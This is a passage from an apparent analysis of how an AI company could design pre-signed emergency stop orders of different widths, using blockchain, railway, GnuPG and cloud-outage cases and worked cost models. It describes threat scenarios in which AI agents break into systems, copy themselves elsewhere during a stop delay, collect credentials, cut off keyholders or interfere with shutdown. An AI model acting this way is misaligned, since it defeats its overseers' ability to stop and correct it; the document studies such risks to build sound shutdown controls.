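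An AI company can't yet buy chips that work this way, but it could build a weaker version in software. The program that runs each deployment could request a new permit every hour and shut the deployment down if none arrived. The company could then stop model D alone by refusing to renew its permit. Barnett and colleagues rate controls at the level of the data centre as highly ready, which in their grading means there are no technological hurdles. The permit system would not stop anyone who had copied the model to another machine or altered the program that checks the permits.

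### What an order signed in advance is still for

Of these methods, only signing on the day spares the signers from guessing the target. They name it after the emergency has begun, so they can make the order as narrow as the receivers allow. Template orders leave the breadth of the stop to be set in the warrant, and lapsing licences shift the danger of a generic stop to the renewal service.

Signing in advance is justified because three holders might not be able to sign in time. The July incident suggests this will be uncommon. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems about a week after they first entered Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to gather three signatures. But one slow attack is weak evidence about the speed of the next, and a faster attack could begin by cutting off the holders.

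The example company could therefore rely on its five holders first and keep the pre-signed orders as a reserve. If model D goes wrong at three in the morning and three holders answer, they sign an order for D and the other 13 deployments keep running. If only two answer, the duty officer still has the generic order, and has to decide whether stopping D is worth shutting down the whole company.

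## Limiting what a stolen or premature order can do

If the company keeps a generic order for use when too few holders respond, someone could steal it at any time. The closest working example of a command that people sign and store for later is Ethereum's exit message, which permanently retires one validator.

### Ethereum's exit messages

Each validator has two keys. The operator's computer uses the active key for the validator's daily work. The withdrawal key controls the money locked up in the validator and can stay offline. Ethereum originally accepted an exit only if the active key had signed it. Ryan, Kalinin and colleagues (2023) point out in their proposal *EIP-7002* that when one party ran a validator that another had paid for, the operator could hold the money hostage by refusing to sign. According to the software company Consensys, operators usually worked around this by signing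 an exit in advance and giving it to the customer, who could submit it at any time.

In *Preparing Voluntary Exits in Advance*, Ladislaus (2023) suggests other reasons to sign early: an operator might die, a company running validators might disappear, or someone might steal or hack the machine. With no queue, a validator could be out about 26 minutes after someone submitted its exit. Lido signed early because it had more than 100,000 validators, and asking operators to retire them by hand whenever customers wanted their money back would have been impractical.

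Signed exits used to expire after two upgrades of Ethereum's software. The limit was meant to stop someone from using the same exit on both halves of the blockchain if it ever split in two. But customers also had to keep asking for new exits from the operators they were trying not to depend on. Lion (2023) proposed in *EIP-7044* that exits should stay valid forever, arguing that a repeated exit puts no money at risk and the owner can start a new validator. Ethereum adopted this in its Deneb upgrade in 2024. Lion warned that the new rule would invalidate any exits people had already signed in the format they expected Deneb to use. An AI company that changes its receivers should likewise test whether they still accept the orders in its safe.

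In an earlier forum discussion, *Withdrawal Credentials Exits Based On A Generalized Message Bus*, one participant objected that it did not seem safe in the long term for a staking service to hold exits that never expire. Another agreed but thought the arrangement was better than nothing. An exit copied in 2023 could still work today if the validator is still running. The owner can cancel it only by retiring the validator, which is also the only thing a thief could use it to do.

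*EIP-7002* removes most of the need for stored copies. Since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade in 2025, whoever holds the withdrawal key can order an exit directly. Ryan and colleagues had called pre-signed exits an insufficient workaround for the lack of this power. Similarly, if a customer fears being unable to stop a deployment, an AI company could let the customer's own key stop that one deployment instead of giving the customer a signed order to keep.

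Each exit message names a single validator, so it is as narrow as an order can be. The theft that Lido warns about is dangerous mainly because operators store many of these messages together. *Withdrawals*, Lido's original proposal, limits the number stored by having operators pre-sign exits for about 10% of their validators and sign more as those are used. This works because a fixed rule decides which validators leave next, so operators know which exits they will need. Lido also decided not to hold the exits itself, because one software fault could then have retired every operator's validators.

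The example company does not know which deployment will fail, so it can't leave nine-tenths of its orders unsigned. But it can store them separately, because a folder with all 12 single orders is worth almost as much to a thief as a generic order. If a different team stores the orders for each model, a thief who breaks into one team's storage gets only four of them.

### Poland's radio-stop signal

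Polish railway staff have a generic stop, the radio-stop signal, which applies the emergency brakes of every train within range. Outsiders can also use it. Z Biegiem Szyn's *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023) traces the system to a collision near Otłoczyn in August 1980 that killed 67 people. Signallers knew that two trains were heading towards each other but could not stop either one.

Late on 25 August 2023, someone repeatedly sent the signal around Szczecin, and the Russian national anthem played over railway radios. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reported that Poland's domestic security agency was investigating. On 29 August, the track operator recorded unauthorised signals in four regions, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. By then police had arrested two men aged 24 and 29, one of them a serving police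 officer. One senior official said he had no doubt that Russia was responsible, while another said there was no evidence of that yet. A cybersecurity website thought the incidents were most likely a prank, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023).

Misuse was already common. Z Biegiem Szyn lists the rail regulator's figures of 482 to 709 unauthorised signals a year between 2018 and 2022. The regulator noted in its report for 2018 that thieves sometimes stopped freight trains to rob them. Poland's audit office found that the signal had prevented 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017, while the track operator recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses, or about 32 for each accident prevented.

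Poland could tolerate this because a false stop usually does little damage. A transport security specialist told Industrial Cyber that the signal reaches at most several kilometres and can neither derail a train nor change its route. The track operator's president told Radio Kraków that dispatchers and drivers check with each other at once and that trains move again within minutes. He had an interest in reassuring passengers, but in a later case Poland's security agency warned of greater danger. It announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, and said this had risked a major disaster (ABW, 2025).

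Safety investigators still want staff to use the signal. In June 2025, after an accident at a level crossing, they recommended requiring signallers to send it if the crossing's automatic equipment fails as a train approaches, according to the State Commission on Railway Accident Investigation's *Annual Report 2024*.

Replacing the system is slow. Poland's infrastructure ministry said that the old signal could not be switched off completely until a digital radio network was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). At the time, the network covered about 1,600 kilometres of track, with 13,800 more planned and no completion date. Testing on one of the main lines was due to start in August 2026, according to Railway PRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line*.

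A signed stop order is much harder to fake than the railway radio-stop signal, but signing doesn't protect against theft, because a stolen order's signature is genuine. Someone who steals a generic order can stop everything the company runs, whereas someone who misuses a railway radio stops a few trains for a few minutes. The radio-stop signal inherently has a short reach and allows a quick recovery. The safeguards on a generic order therefore have to limit how much it stops and for how long.

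### A certificate that does not work until someone edits it

People can also release an order by accident. GnuPG, a widely used program for encrypting and signing files, guards against a similar mistake. Whenever someone creates a key, GnuPG also makes a revocation certificate, a signed statement that others should stop trusting the key. The owner needs the certificate in advance because someone who has lost a private key can no longer sign one. GnuPG puts a colon in front of the certificate's first line, which makes the certificate unusable until someone deletes the colon in a text editor.

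A thief can delete the colon just as easily, so this protects only against mistakes, but nobody can forget it as they might a password. The example company could similarly require the duty officer to type the number of deployments an order will stop. An officer who meant to stop one deployment but had opened the generic order would have to type 14, and would probably notice the error.

### Settings for each width

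A colon alone doesn't protect an order against theft, and broader orders need more protection. The company might choose the settings below. The figures are illustrative, and an order for one of the three internal systems counts as a single order.

| Safeguard | Single order | Group order | Generic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of validity | Six months | Three months | One month |
| Who can decrypt the stored copy | The duty officer's computer, automatically | The duty officer, with a password | Any two of the five holders |
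| Time until the last customer deployment stops | None | 8 minutes for model B | 26 minutes |
| When the stop ends | When someone restarts the system | After 24 hours | After six hours, for customer deployments |
| Essential services | Stopped if named | Stopped last | Stopped last, or exempt |

### Expiry, and the pools that nobody could pause

The signers can shorten each order's validity without meeting more often. In January, they can sign six generic orders, one for each month, and lock away the five that are not yet in use. If a thief copies the current order on a random day, the copy will work for about two more weeks on average, compared with three months for a six-month order. If the signers also split the group orders into two periods, the company's set grows from 19 orders to 27. The periods should overlap by a few days so that a slow clock or a late handover does not leave a gap.

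The hack of Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange made up of programs called pools, shows how expiry can go wrong. Balancer's emergency controls could pause some pools only during a set period after launch, called the pause window. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error to take more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Balancer said in a statement quoted in FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025) that many of the affected pools were several years old and outside their pause windows.

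Rekt's *Balancer* reports that an automatic system triggered emergency controls within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every version 6 pool that could be paused was frozen a minute later. The version 5 pools remained exposed because their pause windows had expired.

This is strong evidence against letting a system become impossible to stop as it ages, but weaker evidence against putting expiry dates on orders. At Balancer, the ability to pause the old pools had expired, so issuing a new command couldn't fix the problem. If an AI company's June order expires, the receivers can still accept the July order. The company should therefore put end dates on its orders, but never on its receivers' ability to accept new ones.

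If nobody replaces an expired order, the company may be left without one that fits the situation. When a single order lapses, the company can still use the group order, and when the group order lapses, it can use the generic one. If the generic order lapses, the company may have nothing that covers a system launched since the last signing. The generic order is therefore the most important one to replace on time, even though it also most needs an early expiry date.

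### Encryption and split custody

Encrypting a stored order protects it from someone who copies the file but does not have the password, but it protects less against an intruder who controls the computer that decrypts the file. Lido recommends encrypting signed exits, but its software decrypts them automatically when it starts so it can submit them without waiting for a person. Anyone who took over the computer running the software could probably read them.

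That is a reasonable tradeoff for speed when the order stops one deployment, but not when it stops the company. Opening a generic order should require at least one person, and preferably more. The company can split the decryption key among the five holders using the method described earlier for splitting a signing key.

Requiring three of the five holders would defeat the purpose of the generic order, which is for emergencies in which three holders cannot be found. Requiring two is still better than relying on a single custodian. On the earlier assumptions, a single custodian would be reachable 90% of the time and robbed 5% of the time, while at least two of the five holders would be reachable 99.95% of the time and robbed 2.3% of the time.

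Split custody protects an order only until someone opens it. Everyone present could then have a complete copy, even if the alarm was false and they decided not to use the order. The company should treat an opened order as stolen, tell its receivers to reject that serial number and put a spare in the safe.

### Delays and stops in stages

A delay between the release of an order and the stop gives the company time to cancel a mistake, but whatever the company is trying to stop can use that time too. For example, an AI agent that learned it had ten minutes left could copy its files to another company's servers or collect more credentials. A delay also doesn't help if nobody can cancel the order before it takes effect. A stolen exit message takes several minutes to take effect, but the validator's owner cannot withdraw it.

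The railway stops first and checks afterwards. The company can do the same with its tests, its training and its staff coding assistant, because a mistaken pause there wastes some working time but doesn't affect customers. A generic order could therefore suspend these three internal systems immediately.

Customer deployments could then stop one at a time, two minutes apart. With 14 deployments, the last would stop 26 minutes after the first. If someone noticed after nine minutes that the order was stolen and cancelled it, five deployments would have stopped and nine would still be running. In a real emergency, the faulty deployment would keep running for 13 minutes on average if the sequence were random.

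The duty officer can remove most of that wait by choosing which deployment stops first. If model D goes wrong in May, the officer releases the generic order with D at the front, D stops at once, and the officer cancels the rest. Only the three internal systems stop unnecessarily. The generic order then works almost like a targeted one, even though D did not exist when the signers met. The officer has to sign the chosen sequence, because otherwise an agent that controlled the network could move itself to the end. A thief with the officer's key could put the most important deployments first, but could not add any that the order did not already cover.

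Some evidence suggests that slowing down broad stops does less harm than one might expect. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 705 thefts from blockchain systems. Stops that affected only particular accounts or functions contained the damage at least as well as stops of whole applications or networks, and were slightly faster at the median. But responders chose how broad a stop to use, so narrow stops may have been more common in easier cases.

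Someone has to be able to cancel a stop. If one person can do so alone, an agent that has stolen that person's credentials can keep itself running. Requiring two people makes this harder, but if the stop is false, another five deployments stop needlessly for every ten minutes spent looking for the second person. The company could let one holder pause the sequence once, for ten minutes, and require two to cancel it. The pause would apply only to deployments that had not yet stopped.

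A thief with many single orders could get round the staged sequence, since each order takes effect at once. The receivers could share a count and slow down after, say, three stops in an hour, but the thief could then use up the allowance and delay a genuine order. Ryan and colleagues faced this problem with validator exits. *EIP-7002* lets at most 16 requests through in each block of transactions, and they expected that someone might fill those places to keep honest validators from leaving. They therefore added a fee that rises exponentially with demand. If 16 requests arrived in every block, the fee would start near zero, multiply by about 2.3 with each block, and pass one ether in about ten minutes.

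An AI company can't sensibly charge its duty officer a fee for stopping a faulty model, but it could require a second holder's approval from the fourth single order onwards. The thief could then issue only three single orders, while an officer who needed more could ask a colleague for approval or use a group order.

### Stops that end by themselves

A stop with a fixed end limits the damage even if nobody cancels it. The generic order in the first set was "shut down", which has no end. "Suspend for six hours" would be better. The serial number would prevent a thief from reusing the order after the six hours.

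Six hours should also be enough for the company to find three of its five holders. If they sign a targeted order for model D in that time, D stays off and the other 13 deployments resume. The generic order then only has to keep everything off until people have worked out what is wrong.

If nobody signs anything within six hours, a harmful system could start again. Agents could cause this by keeping the holders from communicating. The company can reduce the risk by letting only customer deployments resume automatically, since a false stop does most of its damage there. Tests and training should stay suspended until someone restarts them. Otherwise, a suspended agent could continue from where it stopped, with any credentials it had already collected.

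Extending a broad stop should take at least as much agreement as starting one. Elem and Talmon point out that temporary emergency powers tend to be renewed repeatedly, citing Israel's state of emergency, which has been renewed since 1948. The company could let two holders use the stored order to start a six-hour stop but require three signatures to extend it. If a third holder can't be found within six hours, the company will have to accept either an unwanted restart or an exception to this rule.

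Narrow orders need less of this protection. Each order stops one deployment that somebody deliberately named, so a mistake is easy to see and reverse. An automatic restart would also bring back the system the officer wanted to stop.

### Essential services

Suppose the fourth deployment of model A helps an ambulance service answer emergency calls. An officer who releases the order for that deployment alone has presumably thought about the callers, but one who releases the generic order at three in the morning because of model D may not remember that the ambulance service is a customer.

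Exempting that deployment from the generic order would solve this problem, but a faulty or hostile system could then keep running there. If the agents causing the emergency could move their work into the exempt deployment, the order would not stop them. Anyone who can change the list of exemptions would have the same power as someone who can edit a registry.

Putting the ambulance service last in the sequence avoids most of this. The order still covers the service, but its staff get 26 minutes' warning to switch to another system, and the company has the longest possible time to cancel. A full exemption makes sense only if the service has no substitute it could use within 26 minutes. In that case, only the deployment's own order can stop it, and the company should check in every drill that this order still works.

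## Choosing the mix of broad and narrow orders

Even with these safeguards, the company must decide whether to keep a generic order at all. In their study of blockchain emergencies, Elem and Talmon propose a formula that measures the drawbacks of holding such a power and the harm from emergencies on the same scale.

### The cost of holding an emergency power

Slightly abbreviated, the formula is

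expected cost = C + Σ P(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

C is the standing burden of holding the power, which the holder bears even if nothing goes wrong. P(h) is the chance of an incident of kind h, and D(h) is the damage it does per hour. T is the number of hours needed to contain the incident using the power, and B is the disruption the stop causes to everyone else. Σ adds up the results for every kind of incident.

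For a blockchain service, the standing cost is mostly mistrust, since users may avoid a service whose managers can freeze their money. Elem and Talmon estimate it from the service's market value and the tone of online discussions, but recommend treating the result as an aid to thinking, not a measurement. *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post announcing the study, still asks readers how to put a number on it. An AI company's standing cost would include the work of signing and guarding the orders, and any customers it loses because it can cut off service to all of them.

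The formula treats B as a one-time cost that doesn't grow with the length of the stop. That is doubtful for an AI company, whose customers lose more in six hours than in one. In the example below, B is therefore the cost of a complete stop of typical length.

Two terms are missing for the present purpose. The formula assumes that the power fits the incident, and that nobody uses it when there is no incident. Adding a chance of misfit, q, and a yearly chance of a false stop, f, gives

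expected cost = C + Σ P(h) × [(1 − q) × (T × D(h) + B) + q × (T′ × D(h) + B′)] + f × L

T′ and B′ are the time taken and disruption caused by the company's fallback when its first choice of order doesn't fit, and L is the loss from a false stop. To avoid counting the same loss twice, a company using this version should include business lost because customers fear a false stop in C, and losses from an actual false stop in f × L.

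### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. The example company has its original 12 deployments, and each year there is a 20% chance of an incident that calls for an emergency stop. Half of these incidents fit one of its targeted orders. Any order in the safe, broad or narrow, takes effect in half an hour. Gathering the signers and issuing a new targeted order takes eight hours. A targeted stop costs $2 million in lost business, and a generic stop costs $30 million. The standing cost is zero.

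When a targeted order fits, the duty officer should use it, because the generic order is no faster and costs $28 million more. The generic order is useful only on a misfit, when the officer can either release it or wait for a fresh order. If the incident does D million dollars of damage an hour, the costs in millions are:

- Generic order: 0.5 × D + 30
- Fresh order: 8 × D + 2

The generic order is cheaper when 0.5 × D + 30 is less than 8 × D + 2, which is true when D is greater than 28 / 7.5, or about 3.7. If the damage is less than about $3.7 million an hour, the officer should leave the generic order in the safe and accept eight hours of damage.

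Now suppose the damage is $20 million an hour. Releasing the generic order costs 0.5 × 20 + 30 = $40 million, and waiting costs 8 × 20 + 2 = $162 million, so the generic order saves $122 million per misfit. The chance of a misfit in any year is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, so holding the generic order in reserve saves an average of $12.2 million a year.

A thief would not release the order on a quiet Sunday. If someone who waits for the worst moment can cause $300 million of harm, the saving disappears when

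f × 300 = 12.2

or f = 4.1%. With a yearly theft risk above about 4%, the company would be better off without the generic order.

The saving is proportional to the chance of a misfit. If names go out of date because 15% of deployments change each month, as in the earlier illustration, an average of 36% of emergencies are misfits instead of half. The saving then falls to $8.8 million, and a theft risk of 2.9% cancels it.

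Limiting what a thief can do helps as much as making theft harder. If staged stops and the six-hour limit reduced the worst case from $300 million to $100 million, the company could tolerate a theft risk of about 12% a year.

No one seems to have counted thefts of stop orders, so it is hard to say whether 4% is high or low. The closest figure comes from Legitimate Intervention Framework, the website for Elem and Talmon's project. Its *Executive Summary* attributes 127 of 705 blockchain incidents, or 18%, to stolen private keys. This shows that thieves do get hold of well-guarded keys, but a share of incidents doesn't give the yearly risk for any one company.

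### How long a fresh order takes

The most important assumption in the example is the eight hours. The table changes only that number, and its last two columns still use damage of $20 million an hour.

| Time to issue a fresh order | Damage per hour above which the generic order is better | Yearly saving from holding it | Yearly theft risk that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | $28 million | None | Any |
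| 2 hours | $18.7 million | $0.2 million | 0.07% |
| 4 hours | $8 million | $4.2 million | 1.4% |
| 8 hours | $3.7 million | $12.2 million | 4.1% |
| 24 hours | $1.2 million | $44.2 million | 14.7% |

If the company can issue a fresh order in under 1.9 hours, the generic order saves nothing at this rate of damage. That speed is realistic, since committees with a limited emergency mandate typically took 60 to 90 minutes to contain an incident in Elem and Talmon's data.

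The company's five holders, any three of whom can sign, are a committee of this kind. Under the more pessimistic of the earlier assumptions, there is about a 5% chance that fewer than three answer. Suppose the company issues a fresh order within 90 minutes if at least three answer and in eight hours otherwise. The generic order is then useful in only 5% of misfits, and the yearly saving falls from $12.2 million to about $0.6 million. A theft risk of 0.2% would cancel that saving. The saving would be larger if the emergency itself kept the holders from answering.

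The half-hour assumed for a stored order matters less. It matches the median for small groups of keyholders in Elem and Talmon's data, but it may be optimistic for a large company. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, their "red button" to switch off the faulty component was ready after about 25 minutes, and the rollout finished within 40. If every stored order took two hours and a fresh order took eight, the generic order would still save $9.2 million a year.

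### What blockchain emergencies show about width

The example assumes that a targeted order that fits an incident contains it as effectively as a generic order would. Elem and Talmon's data provide a partial check. They judged that an emergency power could have helped in 601 of their 705 incidents between 2016 and 2026. The rest include ten collapses of whole economic designs, which no pause could have prevented. Someone used an emergency power in 130 of the 601, and Elem and Talmon selected 52 interventions whose timing, breadth and outcome they could verify.

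Among these 52, stops of single accounts or modules contained an average of 43.5% of the losses (median 25.8%), compared with 40.4% (median 10.0%) for stops of whole applications or networks. The narrow stops took a median of 90 minutes and the broad ones 114 minutes.

*Intervention Database* (Oghenekaro and Talmon, 2026) measures containment as the money responders rescued or froze, divided by the sum of that money and the money lost. If responders freeze $10 million and the thief keeps $30 million, the score is 25%.

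The score leaves out disruption to everyone else. Halting a network with a million users and freezing one account get the same score if they save the same amount. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about T × D but none about B, and B is the main reason to prefer a narrow order. Elem and Talmon acknowledge this and use the width of a stop as a stand-in for the disruption it causes. Their data suggest that narrow stops save at least as much money as broad ones, but it remains a plausible assumption that they disrupt less.

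The score also includes money that people recover long after the theft. The five interventions that Elem and Talmon attribute to collective votes average 87.8%, the best result for any type of decision-maker, even though votes usually take days or weeks. One of the five, which they score at 100%, is a change to the Gnosis blockchain that recovered frozen money about a month after the theft. An AI company has fewer ways to undo harm; for example, it can't recover a copied database by voting.

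The comparison also mixes incidents of very different sizes. According to the Legitimate Intervention Framework, the median loss was above $100 million where responders stopped a whole network and about $5 million where they stopped a module. Broad stops may therefore score lower because responders reserve them for the largest incidents rather than because of their breadth.

The type of attack also affects the scores. Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Efficiency & Success* gives an average score of zero for attacks on bridges, which move money between blockchains, because the thief can take everything in one transaction. No order, broad or narrow, could have stopped these attacks in time. If such attacks led to broad stops more often than narrow ones, they would lower the average for broad stops even though breadth didn't cause the low scores.

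The data can hardly show cases where a narrow power didn't fit the incident, which is their most serious gap for choosing between generic and targeted orders. A narrow intervention enters the comparison only if someone had a narrow power and found something to use it on. If responders had no suitable narrow power and used a broad one, the case counts as broad. If they did nothing, it isn't counted at all. Some narrow stops in the data, such as an account freeze on the Sonic blockchain, did miss much of what they were aimed at, but nobody can estimate q from these figures.

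The Legitimate Intervention Framework lists further problems with its data. People are more likely to publicise successful interventions than failures, many response times are inferred from public records, and some interventions fit more than one category. Most interventions also saved either more than 80% of the money or less than 20%, so in a sample this small, moving a few cases from one group to the other could change the medians a great deal.

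Some of the project's published figures are also inconsistent. Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Mechanisms of Intervention* reports a 92% success rate for account freezes by emergency committees, while another page of the same website gives 78%. One page reports that responders saved 82.5% of the money when they acted within an hour and 10.9% when they took more than a day. The forum post gives the same two percentages as the success rates for 2025 and 2024, so at least one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

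*Mechanisms of Intervention* lists pre-signed emergency transactions, which closely resemble pre-signed stop orders, among the reasons keyholders' success rate rose from 45% before 2022 to 68% after 2023. It also lists round-the-clock monitoring and automated alerts. Teams adopted all three over the same period, so the figures can't show how much signing in advance contributed.

The data give no reason to prefer a broad stop when a narrow one fits, but they don't help with the harder question of which orders to keep ready for emergencies that no targeted order fits.

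### Rare and very large losses

The distribution of losses is more relevant to that question. Fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents account for about 80% of the money lost. Elem and Talmon describe the losses with a power law, in which enormous losses are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. They estimate its exponent at 1.33 and conclude that the losses have a finite average but an infinite variance, so one new disaster can cost more than years of ordinary incidents.

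The exact curve is doubtful. The researchers cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation, but in the usual form of that test, a value that low is evidence against the fit. Losses are concentrated in a few incidents whether or not the curve fits.

To see why this favours keeping a broad order, go back to the example with its eight-hour wait. Instead of every misfit causing $20 million of damage an hour, suppose nine out of ten cause $2 million and the tenth causes $182 million. The average is still $20 million:

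0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 182 = 20

In the nine milder cases, the damage is below the $3.7 million threshold, so the officer waits for a fresh order and the generic order saves nothing. In the tenth, severe case, it saves 7.5 × 182 − 28 = $1,337 million. A misfit has a 10% chance of occurring each year, and a tenth of misfits are severe, so the generic order saves an average of 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,337 = $13.4 million a year.

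That is only slightly more than the $12.2 million in the original example, but all of it comes from an event that happens about once a century. A company that judged the generic order by how it performs in a typical emergency would discard it as useless. The forum post likewise argues that designers of emergency powers in general should prepare for catastrophic incidents instead of average ones.

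The harm from a stolen generic order could be just as uneven. Most thefts might cause a few hours of costly disruption, while one might shut down an ambulance service during a flood. A company that counts the rare disasters a generic order could prevent also has to count the ones a stolen order could cause. It also has to assume that harm from AI systems is distributed roughly like thefts of cryptocurrency, even though a thief can't take more than a protocol holds and the damage an AI agent might do to other companies has no such limit.

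### Which set of orders is cheapest

Suppose the company in the example now adds its three group orders, one for each model, and they cover half of the emergencies that the single orders miss. A group stop costs $10 million, and a thief with a group order can cause $100 million of harm, a third of what a thief could cause with the generic order. The damage is again $20 million an hour, and a fresh order takes eight hours.

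A set with single and group orders but no generic one then has three possible outcomes. A single order fits half the time and costs 0.5 × 20 + 2 = $12 million. A group order fits a quarter of the time and costs 0.5 × 20 + 10 = $20 million. In the remaining quarter, the company waits for a fresh order at a cost of $162 million. The expected yearly cost in millions, before any theft, is

0.2 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 162) = 10.3

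The table gives the result for five sets, in millions of dollars a year. Each theft risk applies separately to the generic order and to the group orders. The table omits thefts of single orders because they do little damage.

| Orders held | No theft | 2% yearly theft risk | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single orders only | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Generic order only | 8.0 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 38.0 |
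| Single and generic | 5.2 | 11.2 | 20.2 | 35.2 |
| Single and group | 10.3 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 20.3 |
| All three widths | 4.2 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 44.2 |

The cheapest set of orders is different in each column. With no theft, the company should hold generic, group and single orders. At 2% it should hold generic and single orders, at 5% group and single orders, and at 10% only single orders. Because every input is a guess, the differences at 2% are too small to rely on. The broader pattern is that as theft becomes more likely, the company should give up the orders that would do the most damage if stolen.

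**Narrow orders only.** Theft is one reason to hold only narrow orders. They are also enough if the company can get fresh signatures quickly, if its systems change so slowly that the orders rarely fail to fit them, or if no plausible incident would do more than a few million dollars of damage an hour. *Executive Summary* recommends something similar for blockchains. Responders could freeze an account or a module first and seek approval afterwards, and the freeze would end after 24 to 72 hours unless a vote extended it.

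The case for narrow orders also depends on their effects staying narrow in practice. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used the switch many times, but never on the type of rule that ran this tool. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the rule's results and crashed because there were none. The change had reached the whole network within seconds. For about 25 minutes, the crash affected customers who account for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

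If one targeted stop in 20 went wrong like this and cost as much as a generic stop, the average cost of a targeted stop would rise from $2 million to $3.4 million. Targeted stops would still cost far less than generic ones, but the company would have reason to test an order on each type of system before relying on it.

**One broad order only.** In the table, a generic order alone is never the cheapest choice, because adding single orders saves $2.8 million a year and costs nothing. It could be the better choice if keeping the single orders accurate cost more than that, or where a false stop causes little loss. Poland's railways can rely on one broad signal because trains usually move again within minutes.

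The strongest argument for a broad order is that people may not know what to stop. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had an outage when an oversized file crashed the software that handles its customers' traffic. The engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to fail at the same time. Customers were affected from 11:28, and the engineers were confident of the cause by 13:37 (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The remedies Cloudflare then announced included more global kill switches for individual features.

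At $20 million an hour, a delay of this length would change the decision in the example. If the officer needs 2 hours and 9 minutes to identify the faulty deployment, the right single order costs about $55 million, while releasing the generic order at the start costs $40 million. The two options cost the same when the delay is 1 hour and 24 minutes. Cloudflare's remedy, however, is more like a group order than a generic one, because each switch would turn off one feature everywhere and leave the rest of the network running.

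Holding a mix of single, group and generic orders makes sense if emergencies vary a lot, the company can protect the broad orders well, and the duty officer can quickly tell which kind is needed. Factories have long used a similar mix. Under the international standard for emergency stops, described in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a button may stop a section of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines. The areas that different buttons stop may overlap, but anyone standing at a button must be able to see what it will stop. The company's 27 orders need equally clear labels.

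Each rung also saves less when the others are in place. The generic order saves $12.2 million a year without group orders but $6.1 million with them, because group orders already cover half of the misfits. A theft risk of about 2%, rather than about 4%, is then enough to cancel the saving. If the five holders can also sign a fresh order within 90 minutes 95% of the time, the generic order saves only about $0.3 million, and a theft risk of 0.1% cancels that.

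The company should therefore decide on the generic order last, after working out what its narrower orders and its holders can already handle. The generic order's value then depends on how often the emergency itself would prevent the holders from signing. It ranges from about $0.3 million a year if that would never happen to the full $6.1 million if it always would.

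## Releasing an order, checking that it fitted and renewing the set

Suppose that one night in May, an alert reports that a deployment of model B is sending customers' files to an unknown server. Of the example company's 27 orders, 19 are in force that month. The duty officer has to take five steps:

1. Identify the target. The inventory shows where model B runs and which systems share its credentials. The traffic seems to come from the second deployment, but the officer isn't certain.
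2. Choose the width. A single order would stop the second deployment, the group order would stop all five deployments of B, and the generic order would stop everything.
3. Release the order. The officer also calls the five holders immediately, because opening the generic order takes two of them and they may be slow to answer.
4. Confirm that the second deployment has stopped and, separately, that no more files are leaving.
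5. Widen the stop if files are still leaving, or withdraw it once the company has fixed the fault.

### Deciding to stop

The signers prepared the order in January, but someone still has to decide in May that a stop is justified. A bill in the US Congress and a rule at OpenAI put the burden of proof for that decision on opposite sides.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give orders to an AI company after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. The ordered action would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could range from suspending one user's access to shutting down the system, and an appeal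 would not pause it.

The bill does not mention orders signed in advance. Its wording suggests, without stating, that officials could prepare a command early but not make the determination early. In January, they cannot determine that an incident in May has occurred or judge whether a stop is proportionate to it. Officials could therefore keep a library of pre-written orders at several widths, but they would need a new determination before using any of them.

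That finding could take time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The bill also might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing, but that attack began inside a test. Ted Lieu and another representative introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

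According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), automated monitors page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert may also take time to reach them, since OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The company is also working on ending evaluations automatically if the people paged don't respond.

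Under this rule, the staff who saw no need to stop a suspicious evaluation on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false, but the alert was correct.

Such a rule suits cheap stops better than expensive ones. Suppose the example company gets 40 severe false alerts a year and fails to clear one in 20 of them in time. On the earlier assumptions, the two needless stops a year would cost $4 million with single orders and $60 million with generic ones. The company could therefore adopt OpenAI's rule for its tests, its training and single deployments, and require a positive finding before anyone releases a group or generic order.

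### Starting narrow or starting broad

The officer can start narrow by releasing the order for the second deployment and setting a ten-minute timer. If files are still leaving when it ends, the officer releases the group order. Alternatively, the officer can start broad by suspending all five deployments of B and letting each one resume once its logs show that it was not involved.

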